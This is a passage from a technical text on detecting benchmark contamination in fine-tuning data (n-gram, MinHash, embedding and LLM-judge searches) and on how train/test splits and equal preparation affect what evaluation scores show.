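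*Tmax* (2026), which checks training tasks for software agents with 13-grams, notes that longer n-grams produce fewer spurious matches. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports raising n from a tool's default of 5 to 8 for this reason. Its search checks for the question, the answer and any accompanying passage separately, and scores a document higher if it contains all of them than if it contains only the question. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that this search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

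Some tools save time by checking only every m-th n-gram in the training text, so they can miss a short test question. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, states that m ≤ ℓ − n + 1 avoids this, where ℓ is the length of the shortest test text. For 8-grams and a ten-word question, m can be at most 3. With the tool's default of m = 10, the report's search could have skipped 7.61% of the test entries. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand items is small enough to check at every position.

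### Overall overlap and MinHash

One changed word can break a long run of matching words, so it is often better to measure how much two texts overlap as a whole. The Jaccard similarity, s, of two texts is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in at least one of them. The Lisbon question and its near-duplicate share 8 of 11 distinct words, so s = 8/11, or about 0.73.

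Computing s for every pair in a large collection takes too long. Leskovec (2025), in slides for a Stanford course, calculates that a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, which would take five days to compare at a million pairs a second. MinHash with banding avoids most of these comparisons by picking out the pairs that are probably similar.

The program puts all the words in the vocabulary in a random order and records which word in each text comes first. Two texts get the same word with probability s, the fraction of the distinct words in either text that appear in both. This is because the first word among all those in either text is equally likely to be any of them, and the two texts get the same word exactly when that word appears in both. Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each text a signature of 100 entries. The program splits the signatures into b bands of r entries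 each and flags a pair of texts if their signatures agree on every entry in at least one band.

The signatures agree on a whole band with probability s^r, so they differ somewhere in every band with probability (1 − s^r)^b. Hence

chance of flagging the pair = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Leskovec uses 20 bands of 5 entries (he calls them rows). A pair with s = 0.8 has a 0.8^5, or 0.328, chance of agreeing on a given band. Its chance of failing to agree on all 20 is 0.672^20, or about 0.00035, so the program flags 99.965% of such pairs. At s = 0.3, the chance of agreeing on a given band is 0.00243, and the program flags 4.7% of pairs. It therefore misses about 19 in 20 paraphrases that keep just enough words to reach 0.3. Using 10 bands of 10 would cut false alarms further, but the program would then flag only 68% of pairs at s = 0.8.

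These are the results for the six training questions with 20 bands of 5, counting single words.

| Training question | Similarity to the test question (s) | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 100% |
| Near-duplicate | 0.73 | 99% |
| Template sibling (Porto) | 0.67 | 94% |
| Same pattern, other database (employees) | 0.33 | 8% |
| Paraphrase | 0.10 | 0.02% |
| Same skill only (airline) | 0.06 | 0.001% |

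The employee question reveals much less than the paraphrase but is far more likely to be flagged. The results also depend on the unit of comparison. If the program compares pairs of adjacent words instead of single words, the chance of a flag falls to 63% for the near-duplicate and 16% for the Porto question. Single words work tolerably for short questions, but they would make most long documents look alike. *Finding Similar Items* recommends units long enough that any given one is unlikely to appear in any given document.

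An evaluator with 5,000 training items doesn't need MinHash. At Leskovec's speed of one microsecond per pair, a program could compute the exact Jaccard similarity of all million pairs in one second.

### Searching by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors line up, with 1 meaning the same direction. For each test item, a search program returns the training items with the highest cosine similarity to it.

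The paraphrase should now rank high, because "places to stay" means much the same as "hotels". The Porto question should too, and so might a question about the oldest hotel in Lisbon, even though it needs quite a different query. Embeddings reflect a question's topic as well as its task, so high similarity alone does not establish a leak.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often near neighbours were semantic duplicates, using programming problems and a leading embedding model. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8, so a sizeable minority of even the closest pairs were not duplicates. Fine-tuning on near neighbours that weren't duplicates barely changed scores on two of their three benchmarks and lowered scores on the third. These results are a good reason not to delete training items for their similarity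 alone.

The evaluator can instead give each candidate pair to a language model and ask whether the training item gives away the test item. The prompt has to define what counts as a leak. A judge asked to find paraphrases should not flag the Porto question, but one using Spiesberger and colleagues' functional definition should flag it as a semantic duplicate.

To check their judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 items by hand. The judge correctly flagged at least 96% of pairs containing the same problem, whether identically worded or rephrased, and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. It did worse when the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, missing 30.4% of these pairs for CodeForces, a set of competition problems, and 16.5% for MBPP, a set of short beginners' exercises.

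Because most candidate pairs are harmless, a judge with an error rate of 5.5% can flag more harmless pairs than real duplicates. Suppose the evaluator sends the judge the 20 nearest training items for each of the 200 test items, and 100 of these 4,000 pairs are real duplicates. The judge would flag about 96 of the duplicates, along with up to 215 harmless pairs. The flagged pairs therefore need a second check, for which Spiesberger and colleagues used a stronger model.

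### What a search of Olmo 3's training data found

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, because most developers don't publish it. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for Olmo 3, so Spiesberger and colleagues were able to embed all the data used to fine-tune its Instruct version and a random 1% of its pretraining data, together about 260 gigabytes of text. For each CodeForces and MBPP problem, they gave the judge up to 100 near neighbours from each of five training datasets.

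Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems (77.5% in an appendix). A search that checked only the nearest match found duplicates for just 28.4% of the CodeForces problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the CodeForces figure of 75.9% as a lower bound, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data, stopped at 100 matches and used a judge that misses some duplicates. But false alarms raise the figure, since a single one makes a problem count as duplicated. If the judge and the second check together wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pairs, about 63% of problems with 100 harmless candidates would have at least one false alarm. The false-alarm rate for CodeForces was probably much lower, because the first judge never flagged an unrelated pair in the hand-labelled sample. The true share is still plausibly higher than 75.9%, but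 this isn't guaranteed.

The result also depends on a broad definition of a duplicate. When Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort the pairs, it put 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of the MBPP pairs in a category for different problems that use the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the matching training item asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the MBPP problem into the training problem. Some people would count applying a known algorithm to a different problem as learning to program rather than as leakage.

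Spiesberger and colleagues then tried standard methods on the duplicates they had confirmed. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method removed.

| Method | CodeForces (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared string of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| Shared 13-gram, as for GPT-3 | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
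| MinHash (s of at least 0.8) with 13-grams | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Detection of copied code | not run | 0.21 |
| Code embeddings (cosine of at least 0.8) | not run | 0.20 |
| All methods combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

Methods for finding copied text predictably miss shared algorithms, but they also missed some nearly literal copies. The language model classed 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs as essentially word-for-word restatements, while all the methods together removed only 10.87% of the pairs. Code embeddings also did poorly, which shows that a search by meaning fails if its threshold is too strict. Spiesberger and colleagues found all the pairs through embeddings, so the comparison can't measure how many duplicates an embedding search misses.

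Despite these results, developers mostly search for leaked items by comparing text. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published search procedures for nine models. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned searching by meaning, and it didn't describe how the search was done.

They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test of logical deduction, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. This is also a lower bound, because they checked only the ten nearest matches for each puzzle. Any of the methods above should find an exact copy of a long puzzle, so the developers probably missed these copies because of where they searched. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the search concentrated on midtraining, an earlier stage of training. The developers have since fixed the error.

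Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely cause. If the copies caused the whole rise, the inflation formula gives a gain of about 9 points (4.5/0.495) on the copied puzzles. So even exact copies of half a test may add only a few points to the score.

### What to remove, and what false alarms cost

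Once a search has confirmed a leak, the evaluator can delete either the training item or the test item. Deleting the training item is usually better because it leaves the test unchanged, so scores remain comparable with other people's. Deleting test items makes the score less certain, because fewer items remain, and can change the test's difficulty. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so removing the duplicated problems would leave a harder test.

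An evaluator who can't retrain the model has to drop test items instead, and should report the score with and without them. *SRPO* (2026) does this for MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Three problems shared an 8-gram with the training data, and dropping them lowered the score from 81.2 to 81.0. The researchers read the three matches and found they were common phrases such as "find the value of x such that", so there was probably no leak to correct.

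Some searches produce far more false alarms. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a filter for malicious prompts, reports that an early rule based on runs of four characters removed 92–96% of the candidate training rows, so the developers had to replace it. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), matching removed 60,367 of the 346,751 examples in one multilingual fine-tuning set, mostly by mistake. In the *Jais 3* search, one shared passage matched 11,485 documents. The overlaps included Quranic verses and standard instructions, which appear in many texts without revealing any test item, and the developers excluded such matches before deleting anything.

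*MixtureVitae* (2025) reduces false alarms by discarding common exam instructions and any 13-gram that also appears in the benchmark's own training set. This is sensible for a developer searching web text, but it would hide overlaps between the benchmark's training and test sets, which an evaluator needs to find before fine-tuning on that training set.

In reinforcement learning data, much of it built from templates, *What Should We Remove?* (2026) finds that 88% of the reviewed training items removed at a similarity threshold of 0.80 were not contamination. The paper cautions that this figure comes from a sample and is not an estimate for the data as a whole. The figure also depends on the definition of contamination, because the paper doesn't count the same scenario with different numbers as contamination in itself. By Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, some of those removals would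 have been correct.

Losing good examples does less harm to a developer with billions of documents than to an evaluator with 5,000 examples. At the 17% rate in the multilingual set, the evaluator would lose 850, probably the ones closest to the test in format and difficulty. Without them, training may fail to bring out an ability the model has.

One leaked item in a test of 200 can raise the score by at most half a percentage point, as long as training on it doesn't help the model with other items. It therefore seems better to risk missing a few leaks than to delete hundreds of items on weak evidence. Missing a whole type of leak, such as every paraphrase, is much more serious because there could be dozens of them.

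### Finding template siblings

To find template siblings, a program can replace the names and numbers in each item with placeholders and then look for exact matches. The Lisbon and Porto questions both become "how many hotels in [city] have more than [number] rooms". If the program also masks the table and column names in the queries, the test query becomes

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM [table] WHERE [column] = [value] AND [column] > [value]`

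and the query for the employee question matches it as well. Masking only the values may be enough if the score is meant to cover new questions about a familiar database, but a claim about unfamiliar databases calls for masking the tables and columns too. If the program masks too much, very different questions will end up with the same skeleton.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) applies this idea to mathematical proofs. It strips out variable names and constants, then discards any training item whose remaining structure nearly matches that of a test proof.

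If a program generated the items, reading its code is more reliable than masking. The code might choose at random between "How many hotels in…" and "Count the hotels in…", and masking would not match the two versions even though they come from one template. The code also shows templates that have not yet produced an item. This matters in reinforcement learning if the program keeps making new tasks during training, because there is no complete list of training items to search beforehand.

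### An order of steps for a small training set

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* used several methods to check a small set of 1,535 training tasks against 12 groups of benchmark tasks. The researchers found no identical texts and no shared runs of 13 tokens, and the highest Jaccard similarity on 5-grams was 0.006. They also reviewed the meaning of 190 candidate pairs and reported that none was a leak. But they had chosen those pairs by overlap in wording, so the review might have missed a thorough paraphrase. An embedding search would have made the result more convincing.

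For 5,000 training items and 200 test items, this order should work:

1. Write down where each training item came from, and look closely at any that share a source with a test. The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro compared their training data with four internal tests while building it. They later found a 27.1% overlap with a public Russian test whose source repository they had used for training.
2. Normalise all the text and look for exact matches between questions, and between answers if these are long enough to be distinctive.
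3. Compute the word overlap for all million pairs, without MinHash, and read the pairs with the highest scores. Choose n-grams short enough to fit inside the shortest test question.
4. Mask names and numbers and look for exact matches again. Read the generating code if there is any. Keep a record of the siblings, including those that stay in the training set, because a split by family will need it.
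5. Embed everything and take the 50 nearest training items for each test item, which gives 10,000 pairs. Add any doubtful pairs from the earlier steps.
6. Have a language model judge these pairs by a written definition of a leak, and have a person check the ones it flags. The person should also read a random sample of the pairs it passed, to estimate how many leaks it missed.
7. Delete the confirmed leaks from the training set, along with any copies or fragments made from them. Save the deleted items in case a second training run is needed to measure their effect.

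An evaluator can test the whole search procedure by writing paraphrases and siblings of 20 test items and hiding them in a copy of the training set. If the search finds only 12 of the 20, then finding no leaks in the real set is weak evidence that there are none. Even a search that finds all 20 covers only the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data may also have included test items, and if the developer hasn't published that data, the evaluator can look for signs of this only in the model's behaviour.

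## Why can a random split mislead even when no test item has leaked?

In the database example, the evaluator drew 200 of one benchmark's 400 questions at random for training and kept the other 200 for the test. Suppose the search for leaks worked perfectly, so no training question gives away a test question, and the score still rises by 20 points after fine-tuning. Some of that rise may come from learning how this benchmark works, which doesn't help the model query other databases.

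The people who write a benchmark make many small decisions once and apply them to every question. For example, "Which hotel has the most rooms?" could call for the hotel's name alone, or for the name and the number of rooms. If the answer key always contains only the name, the grading program rejects a query that returns both. A model trained on 200 of the benchmark's questions will have learned this convention, which a model new to the benchmark would have to guess. The questions also tend to be similar in difficulty. If none of them needs more than two tables, the model may learn not to write more complicated queries, which helps on this test but would hurt on a harder one. Items generated by a program are usually even more alike, because they all come from the same few lines of code.

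A random split spreads these regularities evenly across both sets, so the test score is a fair estimate of how the trained model would do on further questions from the same source. But the evaluator usually wants to make a claim about database queries in general, and a test from the same pool doesn't measure how the model would do on questions from other sources.

A within-benchmark gain is an improvement that extends to unseen items from the same benchmark but not to a control benchmark, a different test of the same ability. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization and ran a series of fine-tuning experiments to look for it.

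### Training on half of a benchmark

The researchers split each benchmark into two halves, trained the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of the "seen" half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the step-by-step solutions that Olmo 3 was trained to imitate.

The clearest result came from the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Each item is a long story with two suspects, and the model has to name the murderer. A program builds a tree of facts about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, adds some facts that merely look suspicious, and has a language model turn the tree into a story. There are 250 mysteries, so each half had 125. The researchers made semantic duplicates by having a new story written from the same tree, from the tree with one of the merely suspicious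 facts changed, or from the tree with everything about the innocent suspect changed. The control benchmark was TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles.

| Training items | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | TrueDetective (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| One suspicious fact changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
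| All facts about the innocent suspect changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Most similar texts in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| Most similar texts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data | – | 65.3 | 26.7 |

Accuracy rose by 20 to 22 points on the unseen half and by almost the same amount on the seen half. If the model had memorised who the murderers were, only the seen half would have improved. An evaluator who compared the two halves to check for memorisation would find nothing wrong.

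The gain is larger than it looks, because a model that guesses between two suspects is right half the time. If the model solves a share k of the mysteries and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus 1. By this rough calculation, the share that the model solved without guessing rose from 32% to about 75%.

The likely reason is that every story is built from the same kind of tree. A model that has learned to check each suspect for means, motive and opportunity, and to ignore facts that are only suspicious, has a method for solving any mystery the program could produce. One could even call all 250 mysteries duplicates of one another under Spiesberger and colleagues' functional definition, since learning to solve some of them was apparently enough to solve most of the others. On that view, the unseen half had leaked in the same way that template siblings leak.

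### Two benchmarks with weaker results

The researchers ran the same experiment on ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, with the school science questions in ARC-Challenge as the control. They also ran it on MBPP, a set of programming exercises, with HumanEval as the control.

| Benchmark and training items | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
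| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic: reworded, clues reordered, categories replaced | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic: most similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: reworded, with new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP: most similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

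Training on exact copies of half of ZebraLogic raised the score on the other half by 6.5 points, but training on semantic duplicates either had no effect or lowered the score. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that making three changes at once made the puzzles and their solutions too different in form from the test. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because about half of the puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, so many of the "unseen" puzzles weren't new to the model.

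On MBPP, training on exact copies mostly led to memorisation, with scores rising 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half. Training on reworded problems with new solutions raised both halves by similar amounts, 8.7 and 7.2 points. It also raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than the gain on MBPP, so the improvement wasn't specific to MBPP. It may have come from the training material, since Claude Opus 4.5 had written several different solutions to each problem and put an explanatory comment above each line of code. Chance may also explain some of the gains. If we treat the runs as independent, the 7.2-point gain is only about one and a half standard errors from zero, and the 11.7-point gain is a little over two.

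Training on half of a benchmark therefore prepares a model for the other half much better on some benchmarks than on others, probably depending on how uniform the items are. MuSR mysteries all require much the same chain of reasoning, while one MBPP problem may involve computing the volume of a sphere and the next finding the even numbers in a list.

In the rows for the most similar texts, the training data was near neighbours that weren't duplicates, and none of the scores rose much. This suggests that training on the same topic isn't enough to produce the gains. The test is weak for MuSR, because the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and contained nothing like a MuSR mystery. Training on detective puzzles by other writers would have been more informative. The MBPP comparison is better, since the data contained plenty of closely related programming tasks.

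### How strong is the evidence that the gains are shallow?

Olmo 3 could have improved at solving mysteries in general even though its TrueDetective score stayed flat. The test is hard for the model, which started at 28.3% when random guessing scores about 24%. If a puzzle takes four skills, a model that acquires only one of them still won't solve it. The standard error on each score is also about 3.3 points, so a real gain of less than about nine points would be hard to tell from chance.

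Olmo 3 scores well above chance on ARC-Challenge, but practice with logic grids is unlikely to improve a model's answers to science questions.

HumanEval is therefore the only control that tests the same ability at a suitable difficulty, and the model's score on it rose. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the controls whose scores stayed flat are only weak evidence against transfer, and they recommend using controls on which the model scores well above chance. Their experiments show convincingly that training on half of a benchmark can raise the score on the other half without any leak, but they are much less convincing on whether the training helped with anything else.

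### A smaller dose in a larger training set

An evaluator may train only on benchmark items, whereas a developer's training set contains mostly other material. To imitate a developer, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of three models on 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. In a second run, they replaced 500 of the examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 mysteries in the seen half. In a third, they used 500 exact copies instead. These are the scores on the unseen half after ten epochs.

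| Model | Before (%) | Clean data (%) | 500 semantic duplicates (%) | 500 exact copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The semantic duplicates added between 9.9 and 11.4 points compared with clean data, and each of these differences is statistically significant.

Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean run got worse. Its score on the unseen half fell from 57.4% after five epochs to 51.0% after ten, which is about chance. An evaluator choosing a checkpoint with a validation set would probably have kept the earlier one, and if we compare each run's best score at those two checkpoints, the gap is only 5 points. The Qwen models' clean runs were still improving between epochs five and ten, so this objection doesn't apply to them. The contaminated Qwen3 also did modestly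 better on TrueDetective, another hint that the gains aren't always confined to the benchmark.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the proportion of duplicates in their training set as realistic, which is true for each test item but less clearly true for the set as a whole. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, then applied this rate to all 125 MuSR mysteries at once, so MuSR material made up 5% of the training set. The Olmo 3 data they searched contains no natural duplicates of MuSR items.

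The inflation formula, p·(a − b), leaves out this effect on the other items. If r₀ is what their accuracy r would have been without the leak, the full formula is

inflation = p·(a − b) + (1 − p)·(r − r₀)

When its training data included exact copies of half the benchmark, Qwen3.5 scored 100% on that half and 75.0% on the unseen half. With clean training data, it scored 62.3% and 63.3%. The leak therefore inflated the overall score by 0.5 × 37.7 + 0.5 × 11.7, or 24.7 points. The shorter formula would have given only about 19. An evaluator who discovered the copies and dropped those items from the test would report 75.0%, still 11.7 points above the clean run's score on the same items.

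### Did 125 mysteries teach the model or bring something out?

Olmo 3's rise from 66% to 87% after training on 125 mysteries could be a sign that it already had the ability. The gain is large for so little data, and earlier studies of elicitation found that training a model to use an ability it already has takes far less information than teaching it a new one. Olmo 3 Instruct is also not a reasoning model, so its developers didn't train it to work through problems at length before answering. The demonstrations may simply have got it to do so.

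On the other hand, the demonstrations came from a model that solves 91.6% of these mysteries, and training on exact copies took Olmo 3 to 87.1%. With GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher, which solves 84.0%, the same training took Olmo 3 to 82.5%. Each student scored slightly below its teacher. If training had only brought out a fixed amount of latent ability, the choice of teacher should have mattered less. But a weaker teacher also makes more mistakes, which could hold a student back whether or not it already had the ability. The weaker teacher also produced nearly four-fifths of the gain that the stronger one did, although GPT-4.1 mini is well ahead of an untrained Olmo 3 and could have taught it something too.

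Training most likely taught a short procedure for one kind of puzzle, using skills the model already had, such as following a story and keeping track of facts about two people. A procedure this short doesn't take many examples to learn, so the small training set doesn't establish whether Olmo 3 could already solve these puzzles, and it would be risky to report 87% as its existing ability. Training on Olmo 3's own correct solutions would have been a better test, because they don't come from a stronger teacher.

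For mysteries from this generator, 87% is a fair estimate of what someone could make the model do. Telling whether it holds for other mysteries requires a control benchmark that could have detected the difference.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, start from the same fact but focus on comparisons between models, which are unfair if some have had more practice than others. They use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the test's tasks during training. Unlike training on test items, this isn't cheating in their view. For example, a developer may add question-and-answer material to the pretraining text, or choose whichever of two text mixtures gives better benchmark scores.

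Developers can do this deliberately without leaking anything. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to the training examples of ten benchmarks, after removing documents that overlap with the tests. Models pretrained on the top-ranked documents did better on nine of the ten benchmarks, and matched the average performance of a strong existing selection method with less than half the computing power. However, their broader abilities were somewhat weaker. When the researchers instead targeted 39 other benchmarks, the resulting models remained competitive on the original ten.

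Since nobody can ban such preparation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving it to every model. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't forbid altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

They tested the idea on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. To compare older and newer models at equal computing power, they fitted this equation to the scores:

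A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The main term is θ, the number of extra points a newer model gets for the same computing power. It was estimated at 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

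The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material for three epochs. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. Afterwards θ was 0.5 points on both tests, which is indistinguishable from zero. The older models gained much more from the training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

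Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions to find out what the newer models had practised. In a cloze test, the evaluator measures how probable the model finds each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options, and counts the most probable answer as its choice. With cloze questions, newer and older models did about equally well on ARC-Challenge and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When the same questions listed four lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Their lead on MMLU shrank to 0.8 points when the researchers turned its questions into cloze questions. The newer models had apparently got better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more. Leaked test items are hard to reconcile with this pattern because they should have helped in either format.

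They also created the advantage on purpose by fine-tuning a group of older models on the task material. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than older models without this fine-tuning, a slightly larger lead than the newer models had. Training both groups further removed the difference again.

After training on 600,000 maths problems, the older models had caught up on GSM8K, but the training may have taught them how to do the maths. GSM8K has no equivalent of the cloze test to show that only the format was unfamiliar. The result supports a claim about what models of a given size can reach with the same preparation, which is enough for a fair comparison, but not a claim about what any of them could do beforehand.

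Task training also changed how ability appeared to depend on scale. Without it, small models score at chance on MMLU, and scores start to rise only at around 10²² operations of pretraining. After training on 64,000 examples, the rise started at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as many. Anyone trying to predict a dangerous capability therefore has reason to fine-tune small models before concluding that they show no sign of it.

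### Train-before-test

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied equal preparation on a larger scale, using 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they fine-tuned it on that benchmark's training set for five epochs and chose the best checkpoint using a validation set. This required 1,464 fine-tuned models.

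They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 when they tested the models directly to 0.76 after training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

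After training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rose with the computing power used in pretraining. How well base models predicted ordinary text published after their training, measured before any fine-tuning, predicted their later rankings well (τ = 0.78). This suggests that the agreement reflects something about the models and isn't just a side effect of fine-tuning. However, the largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and such large size differences make agreement easier. It isn't clear that the method would rank two leading models of similar size as reliably.

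Zhang and colleagues say that the method measures a model's potential, and that direct testing is still the way to measure its current performance. Others have used the idea to choose among partly trained models. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tunes base models on the same material from one domain and fits a learning curve to each, because scores before fine-tuning don't fully show what a model could reach. It also shows that equal preparation can be difficult to define. In one comparison, it used the same data but fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining by different amounts, because the early ones were worse at following instructions.

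### Equal preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set of their own, and the choice of a substitute can change the score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, one small maths model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16 points depending on which of four collections supplied its 1,000 training examples.

The paper's method doesn't need such a collection. The model first trains by reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, to get used to the form of the task. It then trains on the test questions without their answers. It attempts each question many times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and scatters the rest over many wrong answers. The right answer is then the most common, so training makes it more frequent. But if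 the model gives the same wrong answer in half of its attempts, training reinforces the mistake. The method therefore mostly strengthens the model's existing tendencies, and can teach it less than demonstrations from a stronger model can.

Before this training, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led their base model by 27 points on average, but afterwards the lead nearly disappeared. Some of the original gap may be due to differences in testing, because those scores came from several earlier papers. Models trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage. This fits the suspicion that Olmo 3 learned something from Claude Opus 4.5 in the MuSR experiment.

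To check whether training on test questions caused overfitting, the researchers trained on a random half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both. This rules out memorised answers, but it can't rule out a gain limited to the benchmark, because Olmo 3 also did equally well on both halves of MuSR.

### What equal preparation repairs

Training models equally for a benchmark before comparing them makes the comparison fairer, and the ranking is more likely to hold on other benchmarks. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, the models were also trained for each of those other benchmarks, so the study doesn't test whether training for one benchmark alone improves performance on another.

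Suppose two models score 45% and 60% on the database test, and both reach 75% after training on the same 200 questions. It seems fair to conclude that neither is better suited to learning this kind of question, but the 75% doesn't show whether either model could query a hospital's records when someone else writes the questions. Both may have learned the conventions of the same answer key, and because those conventions raise both scores equally, comparing the models would not reveal this.

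The same problem arises with a medical benchmark on which the test-time method was also tried. The benchmark asks models to diagnose patients from their history, examination findings and test results. Base models did poorly before the training and reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after it. This doesn't show that they could match doctors on records from another hospital, laid out differently and covering other illnesses.

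Misleading scores from a random split matter most when the evaluator needs to know a model's absolute level of performance. A buyer choosing between two models can often manage with a ranking, but a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what it can do outside the test. Measuring that requires test items that differ systematically from the training items.

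## Should one hold out items, templates, task families or whole domains?

Suppose the 400 questions in the database example are about ten databases. A random split by item can put the Lisbon question in the test set and its Porto counterpart in the training set. A template split prevents this by keeping all questions with the same query pattern on one side. The evaluator could also hold out a wider task family, such as every question about the hotel database. To hold out the whole domain, the evaluator would train the model on other work, such as writing Python programs, and use database queries only in the test. A split by date puts questions written before a certain day in the training set and later ones in the test set.

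| Kept out of training | Claim a good test score supports | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | The model can answer more questions from the same pool | Template siblings, shared sources, the benchmark's conventions | Almost none |
| Templates | It can handle new question patterns in familiar settings | Table and column names, the writers' habits | Rare patterns dominate the test |
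| Wider task families | It can handle a new database, code project or environment | Methods and conventions that several families share | Training may leave some ability hidden |
| Whole domains | It can do a kind of work it didn't practise in fine-tuning | Test items in the pretraining data | The highest risk of hidden ability, and often one training run per domain |
| Everything after a date | It can handle the next tasks from the same source | Old tasks that somebody has reworked, new siblings of old templates | Few new tasks, and the test soon goes out of date |

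Text-to-SQL researchers have used several of these splits for years. The 2022 survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* describes splits by question, query and database.

### Splitting by question or by query

*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) compares holding out items with holding out templates on eight datasets. For the question split, the researchers assigned each question-query pair separately to training, validation or test. For the query split, they replaced the names and numbers in every query with variables, grouped the queries that were then identical, and put each group entirely into one of the three sets.

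They also built a deliberately limited program that picks a query template from the training set and fills its slots with words from the question. It can't produce a new template, so it must score zero on the query split. The table compares it with a neural network that writes queries word by word and can copy names from the question.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template program, question split (%) | Neural network, question split (%) | Neural network, query split (%) |
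|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 100 | 4 |
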